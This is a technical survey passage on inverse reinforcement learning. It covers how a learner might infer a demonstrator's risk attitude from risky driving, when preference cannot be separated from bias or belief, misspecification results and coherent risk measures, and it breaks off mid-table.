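# Learning risk attitudes from reckless or inconsistent demonstrators

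## What a risky demonstration can mean

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent, called the demonstrator, can be a person or a machine. It performs a task, such as driving a car, closing a wound or picking investments, while a computer records each situation and the action that followed. These records are called demonstrations. The learner uses them to try to infer the demonstrator's reward, a number for how good each step or outcome is for the demonstrator. A cost is a negative reward.

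Risky demonstrations are hard to learn from because the log doesn't show why the demonstrator took the risk. A driver who follows two metres behind the car ahead may be willing to accept the danger to save time, may have misjudged that trade-off, or may be half asleep.

### From behaviour to wants

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward and the machine finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that earns the most of it. This suits chess, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. It suits driving much less well, because nobody can specify how much extra danger is worth accepting to save a minute. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with introducing IRL in 2000, and show that economists had separately developed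 much the same mathematics for estimating people's preferences from their choices over time.

A simpler alternative is imitation learning, which copies the demonstrator by fitting an action to each situation, without modelling why the demonstrator acted. It has trouble with situations that the record doesn't contain. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour reveals little about what a tax cut would do. Economists could simulate one if they first estimated what car buyers want. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of also starts by estimating preferences. Researchers inferred from 110 million trips on Google Maps how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes they then recommended scored 16–24% better.

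Behaviour depends on more than reward, though. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's good reasoning, bad reasoning and bias. A demonstrator is then a planner paired with a reward, and the learner sees only the behaviour the two produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this behaviour alone does not determine which planner and reward produced it. Most IRL methods fix the planner in advance and solve for the reward.

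The usual choice of planner is the Boltzmann model, on which better options are exponentially more likely. For two options A and B with values V(A) and V(B), the chance of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (V(A) − V(B))))

where β measures precision. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin; as β grows, the better option wins nearly every time. Economists and psychologists have used the rule for decades as a description of choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a more principled defence: if all one knows is that a person does well enough on average, the Boltzmann model adds the fewest further assumptions. Rawat and Rust report a quite different reading from economics, on which the person chooses perfectly well but on grounds that the observer can't see. The formula is the same, and the "error" then belongs to the observer.

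Finally, risk attitude is how much average reward a person will give up to avoid, or to take, a spread of possible outcomes. Someone who accepts $45 for certain over a coin flip for $100 gives up $5 on average and is risk averse. Someone who looks only at the average is risk neutral. Two common ways to represent a risk attitude are a utility function and a risk measure. A utility function is a curve that converts reward into felt value, and the curve's bend represents the attitude. A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number, such as the average over the worst few per cent of cases. The plain average is also a risk measure. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) point out that IRL methods typically assume that demonstrators use it, although people are often far from risk neutral.

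### One driver, five explanations

Suppose a driver comes up behind a slower car. Hanging back is worth 1 for certain. Following closely is worth 2 if all goes well, which has probability 0.98, and −60 if there is a crash, which has probability 0.02. On average that makes

0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × (−60) = 0.76.

The driver follows closely. At face value, the driver has given up 0.24 on average to take a risk. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Ordinary drivers crash on far fewer than one trip in fifty.)

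Suppose that a learner knows everything here except the crash penalty, and assumes that the driver is risk-neutral, well-informed and error-free. Following closely beats hanging back only if 1.96 minus 0.02 times the penalty is more than 1, so the learner infers that the penalty is less than 48. Every figure below 48 fits equally well, and together these figures make up the feasible set. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the general problem that several rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. The algebra is correct, but the set excludes the true penalty of 60 because the learner assumed the wrong planner.

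Perhaps the driver minds a crash less than the figure of 60 implies. If the −60 feels like −40, following closely has an expected utility of 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 40 = 1.16, and it is the right choice for this driver. The driver's utility function leaves 1 and 2 unchanged but raises −60 to −40, which makes it risk-seeking. This is the favourable case for learning risk attitudes.

The driver may instead feel the full −60 but believe that the chance of a crash is 1%, which gives 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 60 = 1.38. Such mistakes are common with money. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites surveys in which workers on average rated their own employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund. Drivers seem prone to them too. In the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026), a survey of 2,699 American drivers, 78% thought they drove more safely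 than others and 1% thought they drove less safely. Those who rated their own skill higher were more likely to report tailgating or rapid lane changes. However, the same calculation also fits a driver with excellent reflexes whose crash risk really is 1%, in which case the observer has overestimated the risk.

A driver with a systematic bias could state the 2% correctly and still treat any chance that small as zero when deciding, so that following closely counts for the full 2. Biases push the same way every time, so they can mislead a learner that allows only for random slips. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict the smoking very well and still get the person's values wrong. In the driving example, with β = 1, one instance of close following is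 about 1.2 times as likely from a driver who feels the crash as −40 as from one who feels it as −60. After ten instances in a row, the odds are nearly eight to one for −40, although the biased driver, who follows closely every time, feels the crash as −60.

Random error can lead a driver to follow closely even without an odd belief or taste. A driver with the correct numbers and β = 1 will do so 44% of the time, since 0.76 and 1 are close. Tiredness that lowers β to 0.2 raises this to 49%, while a very precise driver, with β = 10, would follow closely 8% of the time. Misjudging β harms learning, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating it is particularly harmful. A learner that wrongly assumes the driver has β = 10 would treat a single slip as ten-to-one evidence for −40 over −60. Even a well-chosen β does not solve every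 problem. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that one fixed β treats every departure from the person's reward as uniform noise, although biases vary with context.

Finally, the driver may be late for work. This raises the gain from 2 to 2.5, so following closely is worth 0.98 × 2.5 − 0.02 × 60 = 1.25. The driver knows the risk, weighs it in full and makes no slip, yet thinks that people ought to keep their distance. This is corner-cutting, which means saving time or effort by breaking a safety norm one accepts. Something similar appears in Zhang and Steinbach's survey, where 95% of drivers called drowsy driving very or extremely dangerous and 20% had done it in the past 30 days, so at least 15% had done something they call dangerous. The survey doesn't show whether they cut a corner or had no other way home.

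Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, point out that the same act can be a willing risk, an impulse the person regrets at once, a last resort, or easy work for an expert, and that the states of mind that would distinguish these cases are mostly hidden from outside observers.

### Why the cause matters

All five drivers do the same thing on the day of the recording, but their behavior differs when something changes. The table uses a mistaken driver who believes every crash risk is half its true size, a biased driver who still ignores a risk of 4%, and an error-prone driver with β = 1. The number in brackets is the value the driver places on following closely, where hanging back has a value of 1.

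| Explanation | Driver learns that the risk is 2% | No hurry today | Wet road, crash risk 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (crash felt as −40) | follows closely (1.16) | follows closely (1.16) | hangs back (0.32) |
| False belief | hangs back (0.76) | follows closely (1.38) | hangs back (0.76) |
| Systematic bias | follows closely (2) | follows closely (2) | follows closely (2) |
| Random error | follows closely 44% of the time | follows closely 44% of the time | follows closely 19% of the time |
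| Corner-cutting | follows closely (1.25) | hangs back (0.76) | hangs back (0.00) |

Some explanations are much harder to tell apart than others. The driver who feels the crash as −40 stops following closely once the risk passes 2.38%, and the driver who is late stops at 2.40%. Recordings from roads of varying danger would hardly distinguish the two, but knowing when the driver was due at work would.

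How much of this a system needs depends on its job. A system that copies the driver will follow closely whatever the cause, so it may make a habit of something the driver did only on a bad morning. A system that infers a reward and then optimises it can do worse. For example, the error-prone driver follows closely 44% of the time but would rather not. If the learner settles on −40, the best policy under that reward is to follow closely on every trip.

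The cause matters less for prediction as long as conditions stay the same. But an automated car sharing the road with this driver will encounter wet roads, and if it has assumed the wrong cause from the table, it will wrongly predict what a vehicle a few metres away will do. Singh and colleagues warn that a robot with a mistaken model of a person's attitude to risk could make assumptions that lead to catastrophe.

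A system meant to serve the driver especially needs to know the cause of the risky driving, because the remedies differ widely. A mistaken driver needs correct information, but that wouldn't help a biased driver, who already has it. A tired driver needs rest or automatic braking. A late driver might appreciate a car that kept its distance, or an alarm set ten minutes earlier. There would be a strong case for leaving alone a driver who really does mind a crash less if nobody else were at risk, but on a public road other people are.

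### What would count as the true preference

All of this presumes that there is a right answer for the learner to find, and "true risk preference" has at least three meanings.

One reading is that a risky demonstration shows the demonstrator's revealed preferences, which Beshears and colleagues define as the tastes that make sense of a person's observed actions. For the driver, that is a crash cost below 48. Choices have a good deal in their favour as evidence, because they have real consequences and are easy to record. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) grants that the data are accessible, but objects that they are reliable only for choices people actually face, and that it is unclear why they should have any authority over what a machine ought to do.

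It can also mean what the person endorses on reflection. This is close to what Beshears and colleagues call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and they use a simple example to show why choices may not reveal them. In the example, an effort costs 4 and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and the person halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. In advance, the effort is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so the person plans to make it. When the moment comes, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and the person backs out. Both the plan and the reversal are choices, and observing more choices won't settle which one to honour. The hurried driver, who resolved at breakfast to keep a proper distance, is in a similar position. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference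 is evidence about those things and a poor target in itself.

Reflection can also mislead, because people may judge a risk by how it turned out. Of every hundred close-following trips, 98 end with a reward of 2, which looks better in hindsight than the 1 for hanging back. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, distinguish judging behaviour by the rewards it collected from judging it by how far its decisions fell short of the best available. By the second standard, all hundred trips fall short by 0.24, including the 98 that ended well. The researchers suspect that people can judge either way, depending on training and on how one asks. The same ambiguity affects reports of regret. Among the German respondents whom Arslan and colleagues asked about risks they had taken in the past year, 14% of those who named a traffic risk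 clearly said that it had not been worthwhile, against 9% for risks in general. The rest may have endorsed the decision itself, or they may have been content with it only because it turned out well.

The remaining option is to rely on what the person says. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared this with relying on choices. In the experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only the earlier choices matched 74% of each person's later ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions and 65% for an agent given no information about the person. Choices were slightly more predictive, but the experiment treated later choices as the person's true preferences, so it could not have shown that the instructions were closer to what the person would endorse.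 Ellis and Huang note that where words and choices diverge, the true preference may be unclear.

Other evidence favours self-reports. Arslan and colleagues cite comparisons in which people's answers to plain survey questions about risk were steadier over time than their choices in laboratory lotteries, and better predicted the risks they took in real life. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference and found correlations of about 0.1 or less between self-reported appetite for risk and choices in behavioural tasks. Correlations this low leave open whether each person has a single stable risk attitude.

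## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preference from bias

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner can't work out what a driver wants from behaviour alone, even if the driver has one stable risk attitude. Their proof assumes that the learner has already recorded enough driving to predict what the driver will do in any situation, so more recordings would add nothing.

### Six explanations of one driver

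In this setup, a policy is a rule for what the demonstrator does in every situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy if the planner turns the reward into that policy. The learner has to choose among the compatible pairs.

Many pairs of a planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy, meaning that the planner returns that policy when given the reward. Every possible reward belongs to at least one such pair, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns the observed policy.

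As an example involving risk, suppose a driver follows closely on dry roads, where the crash risk is 2%, and hangs back on wet roads, where it is 4%. As before, hanging back is worth 1 and following closely without a crash is worth 2, unless the table gives other figures. The last two columns compare the value of following closely with that of hanging back.

| Driver | What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | Dry road | Wet road |
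|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | A crash costs 40 | Highest average, correct risks | 1.16 v. 1 | 0.32 v. 1 |
| Misinformed | A crash costs 60 | Highest average, every risk believed to be half its true size | 1.38 v. 1 | 0.76 v. 1 |
| Habitual | Nothing at all | Fixed habit | 0 v. 0 | 0 v. 0 |
| Contented | Whatever the driver in fact does is worth 1 | Highest value | 1 v. 0 | 0 v. 1 |
| Contrary | Whatever the driver in fact does is worth −1 | Lowest value | −1 v. 0 | 0 v. −1 |
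| Reversed | A crash is worth +40, hanging back −1, close following without a crash −2 | Lowest average, correct risks | −1.16 v. −1 | −0.32 v. −1 |

All six drivers behave identically. The tolerant and misinformed drivers are ordinary people. Armstrong and Mindermann call the habitual, contented and contrary drivers degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct for any behaviour. The reversed driver is the tolerant driver with both the reward and the planner negated, so this driver wants to crash but reliably chooses the worse way of getting what they want.

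The choice of pair matters once a machine acts on the reward. If a car took its owner for the reversed driver, the reward it inferred would favour steering into the vehicle ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from work on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that the data can't rule out.

Older kinds of ambiguity in IRL are milder. Doubling every reward changes no preference, so failing to detect the doubling does no harm. If the demonstrator plans perfectly, watching the same person in enough different environments can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Here the ambiguity does affect preferences, and more environments don't remove it. Changing the conditions distinguished the five drivers in the previous section only because the way each of them planned was fixed. If the planner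 can be anything, any reaction to a wet road or to new information fits any reward.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

The usual response to results like this is to prefer simple explanations, and the habitual and reversed drivers do look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps.

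Every compatible pair of planner and reward already contains the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward produces it. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. A degenerate pair needs only that program and a line or two more, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so it is about as short as any pair can be. The pair that a sensible person would endorse is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

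Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the third step but do not prove it, and they label it a conjecture. They also grant that somebody could invent a programming language in which the sensible pair has a very short name. But the reversed driver is a problem even if the third step fails. Reversing a pair takes two minus signs, so if the sensible pair were the simplest, its reverse would be almost as simple.

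Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. The habitual driver still looks simple if the measure also counts the program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but not a mixture that is habitual on some roads and contented on others.

### What would break the tie

People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly sensible planning.

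The obvious assumption that the driver dislikes crashing would rule out the habitual, contented, contrary and reversed drivers, because a crash is not a loss under any of their rewards. Assuming instead that people mostly choose what is better for them would rule out the contrary and reversed drivers but not the contented one.

Neither assumption distinguishes the tolerant driver from the misinformed one, which is the distinction that matters for learning risk attitudes. Let q be the driver's estimate of the crash risk on a dry road, and 2q the estimate on a wet road. Following closely on the dry road then implies a crash cost below 1/q − 2, and hanging back on the wet road implies a cost above 1/(2q) − 2. If the driver's estimates are correct, the cost lies between 23 and 48. If they are half the true risks, it lies between 48 and 98. Recordings from more roads would narrow both ranges without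 showing which is correct.

To separate preference from bias, the learner needs an assumption about the driver's beliefs. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people maximise expected reward given what they believe about the consequences of their actions. Economists often also assume that those beliefs match the real odds, which is called rational expectations. This assumption makes it much easier to estimate how much a driver minds crashing, but it leads the learner to mistake drivers who underestimate the risk of a crash for drivers who are more willing to accept it.

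Another possibility is to examine how the decision was made. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the only hand that could beat hers. Her action is the same in both cases, though the rewards are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That works only if the variable named "cards" really represents the cards, and human brains have no labelled variables to read.

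### Inferring beliefs and biases along with preferences

In practice, researchers have supplied the missing assumptions by listing some ways people go wrong and using the data to choose among them. In an early example, Evans and colleagues (2016) covered false beliefs and time inconsistency, which is the habit of making plans and then abandoning them.

The model describes a simulated person by five things: how much they like each outcome, what they believe about the world, what kind of discounter they are, how steeply they discount the future, and how noisily they choose. The program starts by treating all values within fixed limits as equally likely. It then calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each combination of values and updates the probabilities accordingly. The result is a range of possible explanations, which may include several quite different ones.

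Dividing a reward by 1 + kd when it is d steps away produces time-inconsistent choices. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and beats $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. A sophisticated person foresees this reversal and plans around it, but a naive person doesn't.

The tests used a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode the person set off along the shortest route to the café, passed the second doughnut shop and went in. Someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to the first branch, which was nearer. The program inferred that the person either chose very noisily or was naive, and that a naive person must prefer the café, though not by too much. In another episode the person reached the café by a longer route. They may have been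 avoiding temptation, or they may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. When 71 people explained the two episodes in their own words, their three most plausible explanations of each matched the program's. Another 50 people saw three episodes in which the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. Of these judges, 54% thought the person preferred the café, and the program gave that a probability of 59%. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

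The agreement is weak evidence that the program was right. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, 54% isn't clearly more than half. The judges also share the assumptions that went into the program, so they could share its mistakes, and Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human opinion. The 59% also depends on the starting assumptions, and rises if they make very noisy choice less likely.

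A driving version would face the same difficulty. It could consider the tolerant and the misinformed driver together and report both ranges for the crash cost, which is more honest than reporting one. But the relative probability of the two would come largely from what the analyst had assumed about drivers' beliefs. (The reversed driver would never come up, because no candidate in the model tries to minimise its reward.)

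### Learning the planner from data

Any list of biases will leave some out. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried to learn the planner, using a neural network that takes in a map and a reward and outputs a policy. To match the demonstrator's policy, one can adjust either the network or the reward while holding the other fixed.

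Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a learner cannot recover the reward from behaviour alone if it can adjust both the planner and the reward freely. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and they tested two versions with a further assumption each. In the first, they gave the learner the true reward on 7,000 maps, from which it learned the planner before inferring the reward on 1,000 others. In the second, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained its network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the reward together.

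The 12 simulated demonstrators were a perfect planner, five biased planners and a noisy version of each. The planner most relevant to risk was an overconfident one, which overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended and so walked too close to dangerous squares. The researchers scored each method by letting a perfect planner act on the inferred reward and measuring what share of the best possible true reward it collected.

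| Learner's model of the demonstrator | All 12 | Perfect planner | Overconfident | Noisy overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann model | 79.7% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Network learns planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Network learns planner, starts near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
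| Network learns planner, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 8.7% |

Among the methods that used a network, learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. But a network only approximates planning, which lowered the scores. For the perfect planner, an exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the planner learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

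That conclusion fits the noise-free demonstrators but not the full set. The exact calculation scored highest for every noise-free demonstrator, even when it was wrong about the bias, but it did very badly on several of the noisy ones. Its overall average of 71.9% was well below that of either successful learning method. For overconfident demonstrators, however, learning the planner only roughly matched whichever fixed assumption suited the case better.

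The learner without the near-optimal start was the best at predicting behaviour, yet it collected only 2.6% of the available reward. On new maps it predicted 72.8% of the overconfident demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.7% for the version that started near optimal. A method can therefore predict a risk-taker better than its rivals do and still learn almost nothing about what the risk-taker wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is not confined to contrived examples. These networks date from 2019, and better ones should reduce the approximation error, but they would still need a starting assumption.

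### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfect planner. They too used simulated people, because a real person's true reward is unknown and so can't be used to check the learner's answer. Each simulated person had a single bias, such as optimism about outcomes, an illusion of control or short-sightedness. The learner knew the type and strength of the bias, and the researchers measured how much probability it finally assigned to the true reward.

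In small random environments, every type of bias except one, at some strength, made behaviour more informative about preferences than perfect planning did, and optimism did best. An icy grid helps explain why. The grid has two prizes of different sizes and holes that carry a penalty of 10, and a walker slips sideways on a fifth of all steps. Near a hole, the perfect planner backs away whichever prize is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the prizes from that move. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger prize.

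The same thing happened in a driving simulation where a car had to merge between two others and the learner had to work out which of four possible rewards the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching it reduced the learner's uncertainty by only 0.004 from an initial value of about 1.39. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.696, or about half. When its reward put enough weight on speed, this driver went off the road to overtake the car in front, and that reckless manoeuvre revealed its preference.

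All this depends on the learner knowing the bias. When it wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model, it could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted walker takes a small prize nearby because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one, and the learner infers that the small prize is nearly as good.

Approximate knowledge of the bias still helped in many cases. Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those that assumed the Boltzmann model, and so did learners that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But the only bias that never beat perfect planning was modelled on prospect theory, a psychological account in which losses weigh more heavily than gains. This bias is probably the closest to a risk attitude of all those that Chan and colleagues tested.

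A simpler approach is to trust people's choices less wherever a bias seems likely, by lowering β there, without modelling the bias. Horter and colleagues (2026), writing about people who rate AI-generated answers, object to lowering β for a whole situation because this also discounts the responses that avoided the bias. For example, a learner that gave less weight to everything a driver did in a hurry would also discount the times when the driver hurried but kept a safe distance.

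### How wrong the human model can be

No model of human choice will be completely accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The important question is whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward, and the theorems differ on this.

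Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one negative and one positive result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The negative result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of recordings, one can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but leads the learner to infer a very wrong reward. The construction distorts the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

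The good news is an upper limit on the error. On average over possible recordings, the squared error in the reward is at most

(2 / c) × D

where D is the average divergence between real and assumed behaviour, and c is larger when the likelihood of the behaviour peaks more sharply around a single reward. The limit requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more popular again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition. In their experiments, however, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward. These included simulated biases and recordings of real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

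In the driver example, a small error can change which action the learner ranks first. With a crash cost of 60 and β = 1, the driver follows closely 44% of the time. If a habit the learner doesn't know about raises this to 49%, the learner infers a crash cost of 50, which is a sixth too low, but still ranks hanging back first. If the habit raises it to 51%, the learner infers a cost of 46 and ranks following closely first.

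That tipping point reflects a general theorem that Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for demonstrators who take every available action at least occasionally. A learner using the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to identify the best policies only if the demonstrator's most frequent action in each situation is also the best one. It is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the demonstrator actually follows the Boltzmann model, although the learner may have the wrong β. A learner that assumes perfect planning loses its guarantees if the demonstrator departs from that assumption at all.

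This is fairly reassuring about occasional slips, but much less so about systematic bias. Such bias can easily make the worse action the usual one, as with the driver who treats a 2% risk as zero and so follows closely every time.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike and 0.5 is already very large. They show that the Boltzmann model cannot guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards, however closely the real behaviour matches the assumed behaviour. For example, two people who are almost indifferent can behave nearly identically even though their preferences are opposite. One who very slightly prefers hanging back might follow closely 49.9% of the time, and one who very slightly prefers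 following closely might do so 50.1% of the time.

They also show that a tiny error about how the world works can produce a distance of 0.5 or more. On a road with a 2% crash risk, following closely is worth 0.76 whether an uneventful trip counts for 2 and a crash for −60, or an uneventful trip counts for 22 and a crash for −1,040, so we can't distinguish the two rewards from behaviour on that road. If the true risk is 2.1%, following closely is worth 0.70 on the first reward and −0.30 on the second, and more extreme figures would widen the gap without limit. The same theorem holds for small errors about how steeply the person discounts the future.

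Skalse and Abate criticise the more hopeful result, by Hong and colleagues, which measures error by the distance between the numbers in two rewards. Doubling every number in a reward gives a distant reward with the same preferences, while two rewards with tiny numbers can be very close but represent opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate also object that the result assumes a single best-fitting reward, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds.

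These objections are fair, but the pessimistic theorems also have a weakness, because they describe the worst case over a very wide range of rewards. Few drivers would value an uneventful trip behind a close bumper at 22 times the same trip at a safe distance. Skalse and Abate accept that considering a narrower range of rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the range still includes the true reward. For the driver, that means deciding in advance how much a minute saved and a crash could plausibly be worth, which is another normative assumption that behaviour can't supply.

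### Drivers who learn from experience

So far the driver's beliefs have stayed fixed, but real drivers learn from near misses, and they may learn badly. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among several options, sees whether each choice succeeds or fails, and updates their beliefs. A biased person misperceives some outcomes. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

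An observer cannot tell from choices alone whether a person misperceives outcomes at a constant rate. Suppose that close following leads to a near miss on 10% of trips and that a driver fails to notice half of them. This driver will choose in the same way as a fully attentive driver on a road where the rate is 5%. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the choices can tell the two drivers apart better than chance, however long the record. This result is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's, but in one way more troubling, because both drivers are believable. The result may apply less to modern cars, whose cameras and sensors could count the near misses directly.

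A person with confirmation bias, by contrast, discounts bad outcomes more heavily the more confident they already are. Biechy and colleagues show that such a person has some chance of settling permanently on a worse option, explaining away each failure. The observer can learn something here by making the favoured option fail many times in a row, because an unbiased person gives up on it while a biased one carries on. If the person is confident enough to begin with, a finite number of forced failures can bring the observer's error rate as low as desired.

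Nobody could run this test with real crashes, though a driving simulator could stage near misses. The test can also fail for people who misperceive outcomes at a constant rate. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could ever reveal a confirmation bias.

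## Inferring how a demonstrator weighs bad outcomes

A learner can't separate preference from bias without assuming something about how people choose. One assumption specific to risk is that people compare options using a coherent risk measure, which is a measure that satisfies four conditions. Singh and colleagues built an IRL method on this assumption. It tries to infer both the costs a person cares about and the risk measure they apply to those costs.

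### Coherent risk measures

The four conditions are easiest to state in terms of costs, where higher numbers are worse. Monotonicity means that an option can't be riskier than another if it doesn't cost more in any outcome. Translation invariance means that adding a guaranteed cost, such as a toll of 2, raises the risk by exactly 2. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every possible cost doubles the risk. Subadditivity means that the combined risk of two options is at most the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

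Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of these as a description of people. It rules out anyone who would gamble with $10 but refuse the same odds with $10,000, although a utility curve can describe them.

The best-known coherent risk measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the plain average, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible cost. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a formula that works even when only a few different costs are possible:

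CVaR_α(Z) = minimum over ν of [ ν + (1/α) × E[max(Z − ν, 0)] ]

Here Z is the uncertain cost, E means the average, and ν is whichever threshold makes the whole expression smallest.

Suppose that the car ahead brakes sharply with probability 0.3, which costs a close follower 10, and that close following otherwise costs nothing. The average cost is 3. At α = 0.6, the worst 60% of cases are the 30% in which the car brakes and another 30% in which it doesn't, so CVaR is (0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.6 = 5. The formula agrees, because the best threshold is ν = 0 and 3 / 0.6 = 5. (A simpler definition, the average of all costs at or above a cut-off, works for continuous costs but would give 3 here.)

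Singh and colleagues rely on a 1999 theorem, which states that a risk measure satisfies the four conditions if and only if it equals the worst average cost over some fixed set of probability distributions. The set must be closed and convex, which roughly means that it has no gaps or dents. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its true probability. At α = 0.6, the probability of braking can therefore be as high as 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and the worst average cost is 0.5 × 10 = 5, as before.

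Singh and colleagues call this set the risk envelope. A person is risk neutral if the set contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst outcome if it contains every possible distribution.

### Why caution looks like pessimism

A risk-neutral driver who believes that the car ahead will brake with probability 0.5 also rates close following at 0.5 × 10 = 5. This driver will give up just as much to avoid the risk as a cautious driver who knows that the probability is 0.3. Other drivers can give close following the same rating, such as one who is slightly pessimistic and slightly cautious, or one who is well-informed and risk-neutral but minds the braking more. All four drivers in the table rate it at 5.

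The last column gives their ratings of a different risk. If the driver drops far behind and the leader doesn't brake, the driver loses sight of the leader and receives a penalty of 10.

| Driver | Believed chance of braking | α | Cost if the leader brakes | Rating of following closely | Rating of dropping far behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
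| A little of both | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Especially dislikes sudden braking | 0.3 | 1 | 16.7 | 5 | 7 |

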